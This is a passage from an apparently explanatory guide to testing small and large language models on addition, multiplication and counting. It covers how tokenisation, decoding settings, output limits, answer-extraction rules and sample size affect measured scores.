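Results also go out of date quickly. Patil and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that GPT-4 solved 59% of 3-digit products and 4% of 4-digit ones. In May 2025, the informal test *LLM Mental Math* (2025) gave 67 models seven products, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, with five tries at each product. No model solved the last one. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right and Qwen 3.7 Plus got 34, but Amazon Nova 2 Lite got 10.

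Models have improved, but this test can't measure precisely by how much. In the 2025 run, the program had rounded the expected answer to the hardest problem, so it may have marked correct answers wrong, and the older models weren't retested. With only five tries per product, a model that solves a product 55% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting all five right. Products such as 123 × 456 are also so common in examples that the answers may be in a model's training data.

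### Testing addition and multiplication on a small model

Random pairs of numbers are a good start for testing addition, but they contain few long chains of columns that each sum to 9. A tester can build problems with chains of one, two and three such columns. Each problem should come in two versions that differ only in the column just to the right of the chain, such as 52,714 + 37,288 and 52,714 + 37,285. A model that always ignores distant carries gets one of the two versions right, so a pair should count as correct only if both answers are.

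The digit just before the chain shows how far ahead the model looks. If that digit is right in nearly all pairs with one nine but in few pairs with two, the model can look past only one nine. A control set of equally long sums with no close carries shows how much of the error comes from length alone. With 100 pairs in each set, a score near 50% is accurate to within about 10 percentage points.

For each wrong answer, the program should record the first wrong digit, the total of the column to its right, and the best match among the shifted sums. The six-digit rule for misalignment works only for long answers, because a few digits of a short sum can easily match by chance.

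Multiplication results need a separate score for each combination of lengths, since a pooled score depends mostly on how many easy problems the test contains. Recording relative error as well as exact matches is useful because a model with few exact answers but an average error of 1% is estimating the product well and getting the later digits wrong. Products with zeros, such as 300 × 400, are a useful control because they have as many digits as 347 × 468 but only one nonzero partial product. If a model fails on these too, it may be getting the length of the answer wrong.

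## Testing whether tokenisation is the cause

Tokenisation is a common explanation for these failures because one token can contain several digits or letters. This explanation is easy to test, since changing how the tokeniser splits a number, for instance by adding commas, doesn't change the sum. Such tests show that tokenisation causes many of the addition errors in some models, but it explains much less about how far different models can count.

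### Three ways to cut a number

| Scheme | 12345678 becomes | Small models that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Qwen, Gemma, Mistral, Llama 2, Phi-3 |
| Groups of three from the left | 123, 456, 78 | Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.2 |
| Groups of three from the right | 12, 345, 678 | no common family by default |

Grouping digits from the right matches the way people write 12,345,678, so a group always ends at the units, thousands or millions place. When digits are grouped from the left, a group's place value depends on the length of the number. Adding a 9 to the end turns 123, 456, 78 into 123, 456, 789, and the 3 in the first group now stands for millions instead of hundred-thousands.

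Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) classified common open models by inspecting their tokeniser files and found that OLMo 2 and Phi-4 also have multi-digit tokens (*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*). The Qwen documentation hosted on Mintlify lists single-digit splitting as a design choice, and the guide *Tokenization* shows Qwen3.5's tokeniser splitting 1,000,000 into single digits and commas. Llama 3's splitting rule, reproduced in Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions*, takes up to three digits at a time from the left.

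Older tokenisers cut numbers irregularly because they had tokens only for numbers that were frequent in their training text. Pythia, a model family that researchers still use, has one token for 12345 but splits 5506 into 5 and 506. According to *Integer tokenization is now much less insane* (2024), the main open models had settled by May 2024 on splitting numbers into single digits or groups of three digits from the left.

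Published lists of how models split numbers can be wrong, so checking the tokeniser directly is safer. *Tokenization and the Arithmetic Cliff*, the source of the Pythia examples, wrongly lists Llama 3 among the models that give each digit its own token. Open models come with software that shows how text is split into tokens, such as the split command in Gemma's *Tokenizer* documentation.

For some hosted models, testers can see only the number of tokens in a prompt. They can then add one digit at a time and record the count, after subtracting the constant number of tokens used by the rest of the prompt. A single-digit tokeniser uses one token per digit, while one that groups digits in threes uses 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3 tokens for numbers of one to eight digits. Bie and colleagues used this method to infer that Claude Opus 4.1 groups digits in threes. Testers should also try several numbers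 of each length, because different counts for the same length reveal an irregular tokeniser. The method can't show whether grouping starts from the left or the right, since both produce the same number of groups.

### How grouping affects addition

The clearest evidence that the direction of grouping matters comes from large models of 2023. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 eight solved examples, then asked them to add two numbers of 7 to 9 digits each. Both models' tokenisers group digits in threes from the left, but commas make them group from the right because no token combines digits with a comma. Adding commas raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4.

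One of their examples shows what goes wrong without commas:

| Grouping | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 830, 208, 0 | 352, 945, 6 | 118, 315, 36 |
| From the right | 8, 302, 080 | 3, 529, 456 | 11, 831, 536 |

With grouping from the left, the first groups sum to 1,182 (830 + 352), or 1,183 with the carry. The first group of the answer holds only three digits, 118, so the fourth digit, 3, starts the second group. When the sum was longer than both numbers, GPT-3.5 answered only 8.25% of problems correctly, and nearly all its wrong answers had three correct digits followed by a wrong fourth. When the sum was as long as one of the two numbers, it did about equally well with and without commas.

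Commas could also help because they are familiar or because the extra tokens give the model more forward passes. Singh and Strouse tested both possibilities. Number signs, dollar signs and spaces worked about as well as commas, so familiarity isn't the reason. Separators that kept the left-to-right grouping, as in 830,208,0, added just as many tokens but didn't help and often lowered accuracy. GPT-3.5 did almost as well when it first rewrote the problem with separators in the right places, so it could convert between groupings but didn't do so internally.

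Llama 3 8B, a small model, has a similar weakness. When Hugging Face changed its tokeniser to group digits from the right, without retraining the model, average accuracy on addition rose from 70% to 79%. Accuracy on subtraction, multiplication and division did not change significantly. When the sum had more digits than the numbers added, the benefit repeatedly grew over two lengths and then disappeared at the next multiple of three, where the original grouping was slightly better.

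Hugging Face also trained models of about 1.45 billion parameters from scratch on the same data mixture but with different tokenisers. The table shows their average accuracy on simple arithmetic problems, which included all four operations and some decimals.

| Digits | Irregular | Threes from the left | Threes from the right | Single digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 43% | 46% | 44% |
| 3 | 6% | 7% | 11% | 26% |
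| 4 | 3% | 4% | 6% | 18% |
| 5 | 2% | 3% | 5% | 14% |

Single-digit tokenisation was clearly better for numbers of three or more digits. Part of that advantage could come from the different numbers of layers Hugging Face gave the models to compensate for their different vocabulary sizes. The two models that group digits in threes share a vocabulary, so they avoid this problem, and the difference between them is much smaller than the single-digit advantage.

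### The pattern at every third length

GPT-5 was more accurate at lengths that are multiples of three, which shows that digit grouping still affected large models in 2025. At other lengths, the model's tokeniser leaves a final token of one or two digits, and Bie and colleagues suggest that these short tokens cause errors.

One way to check other models for the same pattern is to plot each model's rate of misalignment errors (sums with one number shifted against the other) against length and break the curve down into repeating waves. A wave that repeats every three digits stood out for GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, whose tokenisers group digits in threes. It was absent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B, which split numbers into single digits.

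The size of the shifts fits this explanation, because the most common shift is one full token in each case. That is three places for GPT-4o and Claude and one for the Gemini and Gemma models.

### Letters inside a word

Tokenisation matters most when the task is to count something smaller than a token. GPT-4o's tokeniser turns "strawberry" in the middle of a sentence into a single token, so the model doesn't receive the three r's separately. It has to count them using the spelling it learned in training. With spaces between the letters, the model receives each letter separately. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* reports that GPT-4o mini can outperform o1, a larger reasoning model, when the input format matches the units in the task.

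Lists are different because spaces or commas still show where each item ends, even though a tokeniser may split a word into several pieces. The model therefore loses no information about the number of items.

### Same tokens, different results

Bie and colleagues found that the single-digit models they tested tended to misalign numbers more often overall than models with multi-digit tokens. This is evidence against multi-digit tokens being the main cause of misalignment, and it shows that single-digit tokens don't prevent the error. Longer tokens may help because they leave a model fewer positions to match. A 60-digit number is 20 tokens in groups of three but 60 tokens in single digits. The comparison can't prove that longer tokens help, because the models also differ in size and training.

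Small models that tokenise numbers the same way can also differ greatly in accuracy. In *Tokenization and the Arithmetic Cliff*, Qwen2.5-0.5B got 90% of three-digit sums right and SmolLM2-1.7B got none, although both split numbers into single digits and SmolLM2 is more than three times as large. The paper attributes the gap to training on arithmetic, which is plausible but untested. It also reports that 95% of Qwen2.5's failures occur at token boundaries. This is little evidence about tokenisation, because every digit is a separate token in Qwen2.5, so any wrong digit is next to a boundary.

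For counting, the best control is the lists of random strings used by Ait Hou and colleagues. Each string had about four times as many tokens as a common word, so these lists should have been the hardest if splitting items into tokens made them hard to count. All seven models did better on them. The gain ranged from 7 percentage points for Qwen 2.5 72B to 24 for a reasoning model based on Qwen. Qwen 2.5 14B, the only small model among the seven, improved from 58% to 77%.

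Random strings are also more distinctive than common words, which may make them easier to tell apart. The result therefore shows that more tokens don't always make counting harder, but tokenisation may still affect counting in other ways. Ait Hou and colleagues also gave Qwen 2.5 32B lists whose items contained several words, to check whether it counted words instead of items. When the number of items was even, it gave the number of items in about 65 to 78% of cases and the number of words in at most 12.5%. When the number of items was odd, it mostly gave an even number that matched neither the items nor the words.

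### How much of a counting score depends on the encoding

The choice of item and separator, which Dai and Fan call the encoding, can change a model's counting capacity several-fold. They tested 16 models with 11 encodings to find out how much of the variation comes from the encoding and how much from the model. Eight encodings used commas with different items, including Greek letters and Chinese characters. The other three separated a's with spaces, vertical bars or section signs. Dai and Fan repeated the test on six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

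They then divided the variation in the logarithm of capacity, so that a doubling counts the same at any level:

| Source of variation | 16 models | Six open models |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 77% | 39% |
| Encoding | 6% | 30% |
| Particular pairings and chance | 18% | 32% |

Both sets of figures are right, because the share of variation that one factor explains depends on how much the other factors vary. The median capacities of the 16 models range from 12 to 295, so differences between models account for most of the variation. Those of the six open models range only from 27 to 75, so the encoding accounts for a larger share.

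The narrower range is only part of the reason, because the encoding also had a stronger effect on the six open models. A typical encoding changes capacity by a factor of about 1.4 among those six, compared with 1.2 in the larger group. A typical model differs from the average by a factor of about 1.5 among the six and 2.1 in the larger group. These factors are calculated from the capacities that Dai and Fan list.

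Small models are more like the second group, since most of those Dai and Fan measured have capacities between 17 and 35. Ranking small models on only one encoding is therefore unreliable. Even among the six open models, gpt-oss-120b scored well below Gemma 4 26B with commas (48 versus 75) but well above it with vertical bars (122 versus 75).

The number of tokens explains little of the encoding's effect. Across the 16 models, it accounted for about 1% of the variation within a model. Among the six open models it accounted for 20%, but capacity was unexpectedly higher for encodings that used more tokens. Separating the a's with spaces halved the number of tokens per item and lowered capacity in all six. Nobody has explained why the specific characters matter more than the number of tokens they take.

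### Writing the answer in another format

Asking for answers in words showed that Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors of 100 don't come from writing the final number. Dai and Fan used the same method to test whether writing the number limits counting capacity, asking for the count as an integer, in words, as four spaced digits ("0 1 4 2"), or as its last digit alone. Each format requires different output tokens, so capacity should change consistently with the format if writing the number sets the limit.

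| Model | Integer | Words | Spaced digits | Last digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 367 | 295 | 297 | at least 479 |
| GPT-5.4 | 212 | 193 | 212 | 203 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60 | 77 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 75 | 75 | 50 | 70 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 42 | 37 | – | 34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32 | 32 | – | 33 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 32 | – | 8 |

No format was consistently better. Capacity with words was between 0.80 and 1.28 times capacity with integers, with a median ratio of 1.00. Most differences were no larger than those between repeated scans of one model, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did better in every alternative format.

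The dashes mark models that didn't follow the format and, from ten items on, wrote the whole number in the last place, as in "0 0 0 11". The low score of gpt-oss-20b in the last column is also a format problem, because the model answered 0 at 53 of 70 lengths. A tester who changes the answer format should check for such replies before concluding that a model counts worse.

### Tokens as a training target

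The tokeniser also determines what a model has to learn, because the model learns to predict one token at a time. For 347 + 231 = 578, a model with single-digit tokens learns to predict each of the answer's three digits separately. Llama 3 learns to predict 578 as a single token, chosen from about a thousand possible numbers, and if it writes 579, the training signal doesn't indicate which digit was wrong. Baeumel and colleagues (2026) argue that this difference in the output, more than the form of the input, explains why tokenisation affects performance.

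Ordinary models use one tokeniser for both input and output, so the effects of input and output tokenisation are hard to separate. Baeumel and colleagues trained models of 3.4 million parameters from scratch on three-digit addition, with separate tokenisation schemes for the problem and the answer. They wrote all numbers in reverse, units first, so that the model never had to anticipate a carry. The table gives the average accuracy of the five best models of each kind.

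| Numbers in the problem | Answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 100% |
| Single digits | One token | 98.9% |
| One token each | Single digits | 98.6% |
| One token each | One token | 85.3% |

Their main evidence is that models that wrote single digits learned quickly and reliably, whatever the form of the input, while those that wrote the answer as one token often failed to learn the task well. The accuracies in the table support the argument less clearly, because the two mixed arrangements did equally well and single digits in the problem helped models that wrote one token. But these are the best models from many training runs, so the table shows what accuracy each arrangement can reach, but not how easily models learn to reach it. In a second experiment with normal digit order, the best models that wrote single digits all reached 100%, while most of the best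 one-token models reached 87 to 96%.

Baeumel and colleagues also looked for the answer's digits in the activations just before the model began to write. In the experiment with reversed numbers, they could read all three digits from models that wrote the answer as one token, but only the first from models that wrote one digit at a time. The single-digit models did not need to compute the later digits that early.

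In normal order, models have a reason to work out later digits before writing the first, because a carry from the right can change it. A linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the activations, could read the second digit 29% of the time in models that use single-digit tokens throughout, compared with 11% for reversed numbers. Training rewards such a model only for the digit it is writing, so it learns about later columns only what helps with that digit. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that this may be why larger models take account of carries from only a short way ahead, but they haven't tested it.

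The experiment is small, and the input can still matter in a trained model. Singh and Strouse found that GPT-3.5 improved less when asked to use commas only in the answer than when it also rewrote the problem with commas.

A comparison between Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 therefore also compares two ways of learning arithmetic. Baeumel and colleagues found that only 11 of 120 recent conference papers on numerical reasoning described how the models tokenise numbers, while 83 compared models with different schemes without mentioning the difference.

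### Controls for a small model

Five controls cover most of the ways in which tokenisation could cause an error:

| Control | Compare | If the results differ | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-token words | lists of one-token words with lists of words that take three tokens | splitting the items may affect the count | splitting isn't the cause |
| Separators | 8302080 with 8,302,080 | grouping or the extra tokens matter | grouping isn't the main problem |
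| Matched token counts | 830,208,0 with 8,302,080 | the position of the groups matters | any benefit of commas comes from something else |
| Spaced digits | 8302080 with 8 3 0 2 0 8 0 | if spacing helps, multi-digit tokens were probably a problem | multi-digit tokens aren't the main problem |
| Reversed digits | normal order with units first, in both problem and answer | if reversal helps, writing the leading digit first was a problem | digit order isn't the main problem, or the model can't use the reversed format |

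The separator test is most useful for models with multi-digit tokens. In Qwen and Gemma, commas don't change how the tokeniser splits the digits, so any benefit must come from something else, such as help in keeping track of position. If commas help Llama 3.1 8B much more than Qwen 2.5 7B, digit grouping is the likely reason. The versions with and without commas should contain the same sums, so that the tester can count those a model gets right in only one version. If a model gets 20 sums right only with commas and 5 only without, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 250 tests.

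Spacing out digits can make results worse simply because the format is unfamiliar. When Hugging Face forced Llama 3 8B to process numbers one digit at a time, the model's accuracy dropped sharply on numbers longer than a few digits. An improvement with spaced digits is therefore evidence that tokenisation is part of the problem, but a decline doesn't rule it out. For letter counting, the same control compares results on "strawberry" and "s t r a w b e r r y".

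The effect of reversing the digits is easiest to interpret in a model that tokenises each digit separately, because reversal changes only their order. In Llama 3, it also changes how they are grouped. The number 8302080 becomes 0802038, which the tokeniser splits into 080, 203 and 8. The groups now start at the units, so they line up between the two numbers being added. A few solved examples help the model follow the format. The tester should also check that the model can reverse a number when no addition is involved.

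A test for the every-third-length pattern can compare accuracy at each multiple of three digits with the average accuracy at the lengths just below and above it, such as 12 digits with 11 and 13. This keeps the general decline with length from hiding the pattern. A separate score for sums with more digits than either addend would also be useful, because most of the errors with grouping from the left occurred there.

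Grouping can also interfere with the test that starts in the middle of pi. In an unbroken string of decimals, Llama 3's groups begin at decimals 1, 4, 7 and so on, including 199 and 202. A prompt that starts at decimal 201 therefore splits the digits into different tokens from those in unbroken training strings. But many web pages print pi in blocks of ten, where a new group begins at decimal 201. Running the test from both 201 and 202 shows whether a failure to continue comes from the grouping.

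## Testing whether sampling, output limits or scoring are the cause

A model only produces scores for possible next tokens. A decoding program turns the scores into text, an output limit may cut the text off, and a marking program extracts a number from what is left. A fault in any of these steps looks like bad arithmetic. A tester can check each step without changing the model or the problem.

### Temperature and top-p

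Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give the standard formula for turning a token's score y(v) into a probability at temperature T:

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{y(v)/T}}{\sum_{u} e^{y(u)/T}}$$

Suppose the right token scores 10, one rival scores 8.5, and all other tokens score far lower. At temperature 1, the right token has a probability of 82%. This rises to 95% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 68% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability approaches 100%, and sampling becomes equivalent to greedy decoding.

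Temperature has a large effect on long answers. The earlier 13% chance of reciting 200 digits of pi correctly, with a 99% probability for each digit, assumed a temperature of 1. If one alternative has the remaining 1% at each digit, a temperature of 0.7 raises the chance to 75%, and a temperature of 1.3 lowers it to 0.3%.

Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their probabilities total at least p, and draws only from those. With p = 0.95, a correct digit with 99% probability is the only token kept, so it is always chosen. If the correct digit has 82% probability, at least one other token is kept and may be drawn instead. Top-p therefore prevents sampling errors when the model gives one token nearly all the probability, but not when the probability is more evenly split. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens, so with a typical k of 40, all ten digits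 can stay in the draw.

### The repetition penalty

The usual repetition penalty is a number, such as 1.2, used to lower the scores of tokens already in the text. The program divides those tokens' positive scores by it and multiplies their negative scores by it. The table continues the example above, for a case where the right token is already in the text and the rival is not.

| Penalty | Score of the right token | Greedy choice | Chance of the right token at temperature 1 |
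|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (off) | 10.0 | right | 82% |
| 1.15 | 8.7 | right | 55% |
| 1.2 | 8.3 | rival | 46% |
| 1.3 | 7.7 | rival | 31% |

At 1.2, greedy decoding writes the wrong token even though the model scored the right one higher.

A repetition penalty is especially likely to disrupt number tasks because they have to reuse tokens. A model with single-digit tokens has only ten digit tokens. In pi, the first 0 comes at the 32nd decimal place, so until then the penalty favors 0 over digits that have already appeared. After that, it lowers the scores of all ten digits, which makes other tokens relatively more likely, so the number may end early or turn into words. When Llama 3 counts to 100, it repeats only the separators, because it has a single token for each number. Some programs also penalize tokens from the prompt, including the digits of both numbers in an addition problem.

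Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, measured this kind of damage in computer code, which also has to reuse fixed words. They asked Gemma 4 E4B, a small model, for a long program 30 times at each of three penalties. They found no corrupted code at 1.0 or 1.15, but at 1.3 at least 20 of the 30 programs were corrupted, for example with the invented command "writable!" in place of "writeln!". The larger Gemma 4 31B produced no corrupted code at any of the three penalties. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for digit strings or counting, but a tester can make it by rerunning the test with the penalty at 1.0.

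### Loops

The penalty is meant to prevent loops. Greedy decoding is prone to them because each repetition of a phrase tends to make the next one more probable, and no random draw interrupts the pattern.

Sampling doesn't reliably prevent loops either. Lazaridis and colleagues gave Gemma 4 models eight listing tasks at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.95, with no penalty. Without reasoning, the small E2B model looped in 7 of 8 runs when asked for the 88 constellations. In one reply, the first 47 entries were mostly correct, but entries 48 to 88 were all "Volans". A program that checked only the last number would have marked this list as complete. All these loop tests used temperature 0.7, so they don't show whether greedy decoding would have looped more.

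One repetition detector flags a reply that ends with at least three consecutive copies of the same block of 5 to 40 tokens, or contains four identical list entries in a row. It would be useless for give-N tasks because it would also flag a correct row of 40 A's.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't make runs identical

At temperature 0, the same scores always lead to the same token, but the scores can differ slightly from run to run. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a common 16-bit number format. The next number after 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 gives 0.0043, and adding that to 1 rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1 again.

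A difference this small matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues compared a pair of runs in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, and "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in the other. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different word in each run, and the texts diverged.

Rounding alone doesn't explain why a hosted model can give different outputs for the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that a graphics chip can repeat the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times with identical results. The post's explanation, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, is that servers process requests in batches whose size varies with the number of users. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) adds that batch size affects how the server software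 splits up long sums, and therefore the order of the additions.

*The Unseen Variable* describes the lab's demonstration on a large Qwen3 model, where one prompt run 1,000 times at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. With software whose sums don't depend on the batch size, all 1,000 were identical. The same thing can happen with a small model. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test of one prompt on Qwen3-8B, alone and in four different batches. Only the batch of eight changed the reply, starting at token 58, though one prompt isn't enough to tell how common this is.

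Yuan and colleagues measured how much the scores of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters varied under greedy decoding across 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest with 30 problems, the accuracy of a reasoning model based on Qwen had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, which is less than three problems. For the two instruction-tuned models it was below 2 points. With 32-bit numbers, the variation on this test disappeared. The answer to a bare sum or count probably varies less, because a short reply offers few chances for a near-tie between possible next tokens.

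### How repeatable a counting score is

Dai and Fan couldn't set the temperature for 33 of the 205 models in the counting-capacity study. These included nine of the ten large models that they rescanned five times each. Individual replies varied, but the standard deviation of the boundary in these nine was only 0.7 to 6% of the model's capacity.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only model rescanned at temperature 0, was no more repeatable. Its boundary ranged from 370 to 424, with a standard deviation of 7%. The five scans agreed at 83% of the lengths they all covered, meaning the model got the count right in every scan or wrong in every scan. Independent random draws with the same accuracy would have agreed 87% of the time. This shows that temperature 0 doesn't guarantee repeatable results, though one model is too few to show that it never helps.

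The rescans also understate the variation, because most started at 80% of the capacity already measured and would have missed a boundary well below that. Five scans of Gemini 3.7 Flash that started at short lengths gave boundaries of 290, 346, 370, 386 and 394, with a standard deviation of 12% of the mean. The standard deviation for Claude Sonnet 5 was 5%.

A hosted service may run a different model from the one it advertises. Dai and Fan scanned eight models that a reseller offered under Claude names. All eight had a capacity of 460 to 480 and made the same errors at the same lengths, although the real Claude models' capacities range from 92 to 622. The models they scanned under GPT and Grok names all matched one small OpenAI model. The operator later confirmed that it had used a single model for each group of names.

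Most of these problems are avoidable when a small model runs on the tester's own computer. The tester can send one request at a time, keep the software and number format fixed, and run a few prompts twice to check that the replies match. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes that Google describes the output of its hosted models as only "mostly" deterministic and that Anthropic recommends comparing several samples.

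### One try, a majority vote or any success

Greedy decoding gives one answer per prompt, which can hide what a model has stored. Hayes and colleagues gave Pythia 12B the first 50 tokens of a passage from its training text. Greedy decoding reproduced the next 36 tokens, then chose the wrong token because the right one was second most probable. With top-k sampling, the model reproduced all 50 tokens of the continuation in 16.2% of tries.

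They therefore measure recall as a probability over repeated tries. If one try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

For the Pythia passage, that comes to 83% in 10 tries and 97% in 20. With an open model, the tester can calculate p without sampling by feeding the model the correct text and multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each correct token under the chosen sampling settings. Hayes and colleagues checked this shortcut against 1,000 samples for each of 250 passages, and the results matched. The same calculation gives the chance of reciting pi perfectly up to any given digit, although that chance still depends on the prompt.

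Success in at least one of k tries, often called pass@k, is a reasonable measure of memory because a model won't recite 100 digits correctly by luck. It is a poor measure of counting because a model that guesses at random among four plausible totals, one of them correct, would get at least one of ten tries right 94% of the time.

Suppose a list has 23 items, and a model answers 23 in 30% of runs, 20 in 50% and other numbers in the rest. Its accuracy on a single try is 30%, and it gives the right answer at least once in ten tries 97% of the time. But its most common answer is 20, so a majority vote over many runs gets the count wrong. Voting helps only when the right answer is the most common one, and many models' preference for round numbers makes that less likely.

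Single-try accuracy, averaged over several runs, is the best default for counting and arithmetic because it reflects what a user can expect from one request. Yuan and colleagues recommend reporting it with error bars, or running the model with 32-bit numbers if there is only one greedy run.

### Reading the answer from the reply

The addition, enumeration and counting studies each used a different rule to find the answer in a reply. Bie and colleagues removed commas and took the run of digits closest to the correct sum. Hou, Zorzi and Testolin told models to put the answer between two tags and gave them up to ten attempts to do so. Dai and Fan took the last whole number in the reply. The table applies the three rules to possible replies when the right answer is 25.

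| Reply | Closest digits | Tags | Last number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 between the tags | right | right | right |
| 25 without tags | right | ask again | right |
| "25, or possibly 24" | right | ask again | wrong |
| "25 items in 5 groups" | right | ask again | wrong |
| Every number from 1 to 40 | right | ask again | wrong |

The closest-digits rule works for long sums because a correct 30-digit number is unlikely to appear in a reply by chance. It would not work for counting, because it would give credit to any model that counted past the right total. The last-number rule avoids this problem but can mistake a number in a closing remark for the answer.

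Tags make the answer easy to find, but small models often leave them out. Even with the wording that researchers found worked best for it, Llama 3B gave valid replies in only 76% of trials. Format was not its main problem, because it was right in only about 13% of the trials with valid replies, compared with about 10% of all trials.

Repeated attempts can also favor short replies. The limit for counting a row of letters was 256 tokens, but a numbered copy of 100 letters takes at least 300. Such a reply would break off before the closing tag, so only a shorter attempt could count as valid.

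### Replies without an answer

A blank reply can mean that the model ran out of tokens, the service failed or the model wrote nothing. Dai and Fan found 2,183 blank replies among 45,287. Most came from models that reached the 8,192-token limit before giving an answer.

Raising the output token limit shows whether it was holding down a model's score. Dai and Fan gave 16 reasoning configurations four times as many tokens. The August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro went from counting at least 96 items to counting 121. The small Qwen3.5 9B went only from at least 25 to 26, so the old limit had barely affected its result.

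Short output limits are a particular problem for models that explain before answering. Lazaridis and colleagues dropped MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice test, because its output limit cut off Gemma 4's replies before the answer.

Service failures are harder to spot. For two models, the provider returned an error whenever the instructions required a bare integer. The error came in a response with a success status code, so a test program that checked only the code would have recorded an empty answer. Both models could count normally without that instruction. Dai and Fan excluded both models instead of scoring them as zero.

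How missing answers are counted can change a score considerably. Suppose 100 requests produce 70 right answers, 10 wrong ones, 10 replies cut off before an answer, 5 refusals and 5 service errors. The model is right on 70% of all requests, 74% of those without a service error, and 88% of those that produced an answer. A fair report gives all five counts. Requests that end in a service error should be sent again.

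### How wrong a wrong answer is

Exact match is the right main score for these tasks because each has one correct answer, but it treats all errors alike. The table compares three other measures on wrong answers to 52,714 + 37,288, which equals 90,002. The last column gives the edit distance, the smallest number of digits to insert, delete or replace to turn the wrong answer into the correct one.

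| Answer | Distance from the truth | First wrong digit | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90,012 | 10 | fourth | 1 |
| 80,002 | 10,000 | first | 1 |
| 89,999 | 3 | first | 5 |
| 9,002 | 81,000 | fourth | 1 |

Of the answers, 89,999 is closest to the correct value, but every digit is wrong. Numerical distance is informative for counts and estimates, while the position of the first wrong digit is more useful for digits of pi and for carries. Edit distance can reveal a dropped digit, as in 9,002. When an answer has the wrong length, the position of the first wrong digit also depends on how the tester aligns it with the correct answer. Bie and colleagues add zeros on the left, so 9,002 becomes 09,002 and its first digit is wrong.

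The average error can mislead when some replies run on. In the enumeration study, Llama 3B's average error was more than 200, although no target was above 100. Hou, Zorzi and Testolin had capped each error at 512. If 40% of replies hit that cap and the rest were perfect, the average would be about 205. Reporting the median error with the share of replies that run on avoids this problem.

### Can marking create a threshold?

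All-or-nothing marking can make a gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose four models get 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.9% of digits right, and errors in different digits are independent. On sums with 30-digit answers, they would get 4%, 21%, 74% and 97% of whole answers right. The two best models would seem to have acquired a new ability on a chart of exact scores, while a chart of digit accuracy would show a steady rise.

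Dai and Fan cite this argument from a 2023 paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo. In response, they fit their two-rate boundary to all answers instead of using a cut-off such as 95% accuracy. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because each answer is still scored as either right or wrong.

But exact marking alone would produce a much gentler decline than Dai and Fan measured. Suppose a model estimates the length of a list with a standard deviation of 2% and rounds to the nearest whole number. It would be right 79% of the time at 20 items, 47% at 40 and 20% at 100. The large models they rescanned typically fell from 80% to 20% over a range about a tenth of their capacity. An error that grows steadily with length can't explain such a narrow range, so something else must change near the boundary.

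In the enumeration study, exact accuracy rose with model size, from about 10% for Llama 3B to 24% for Llama 70B. There was no sudden jump among the three models, though three are too few to rule one out at other sizes.

### How many trials are enough

A model that gets 18 of 20 problems right has a measured accuracy of 90%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. This range is the 95% Wilson interval, which for a measured rate p̂ over n trials is

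$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

With 180 right out of 200, the range narrows to 85–93%. Even a model that gets 20 out of 20 right could have a true rate of 84%.

Small tests are weak evidence for ranking models. If two models both have a true accuracy of 80%, their scores on 20 problems will differ by four or more correct answers about one time in six. Twenty different problems give a better estimate of a model's accuracy on the task than 20 runs of the same problem, which measure its accuracy only on that problem.

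### Finding the cause of a low score

Suppose a small model scores 11 out of 20 on a set of sums. The easiest check is to read the nine saved replies that were marked wrong. If three contain the right sum followed by a remark with another number, the marking program caused those three errors. If two more stopped at the output limit, they need to be rerun with a higher limit. The other four are wrong sums, which may come from the model or from the decoding settings.

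To test the settings, the tester can rerun all 20 problems with greedy decoding, a repetition penalty of 1.0 and the higher output limit. Rerunning only the failures would tend to raise the score even if the new settings made no difference, because it would retest answers that were wrong by chance but not those that were right by chance.

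## What written working and tools change

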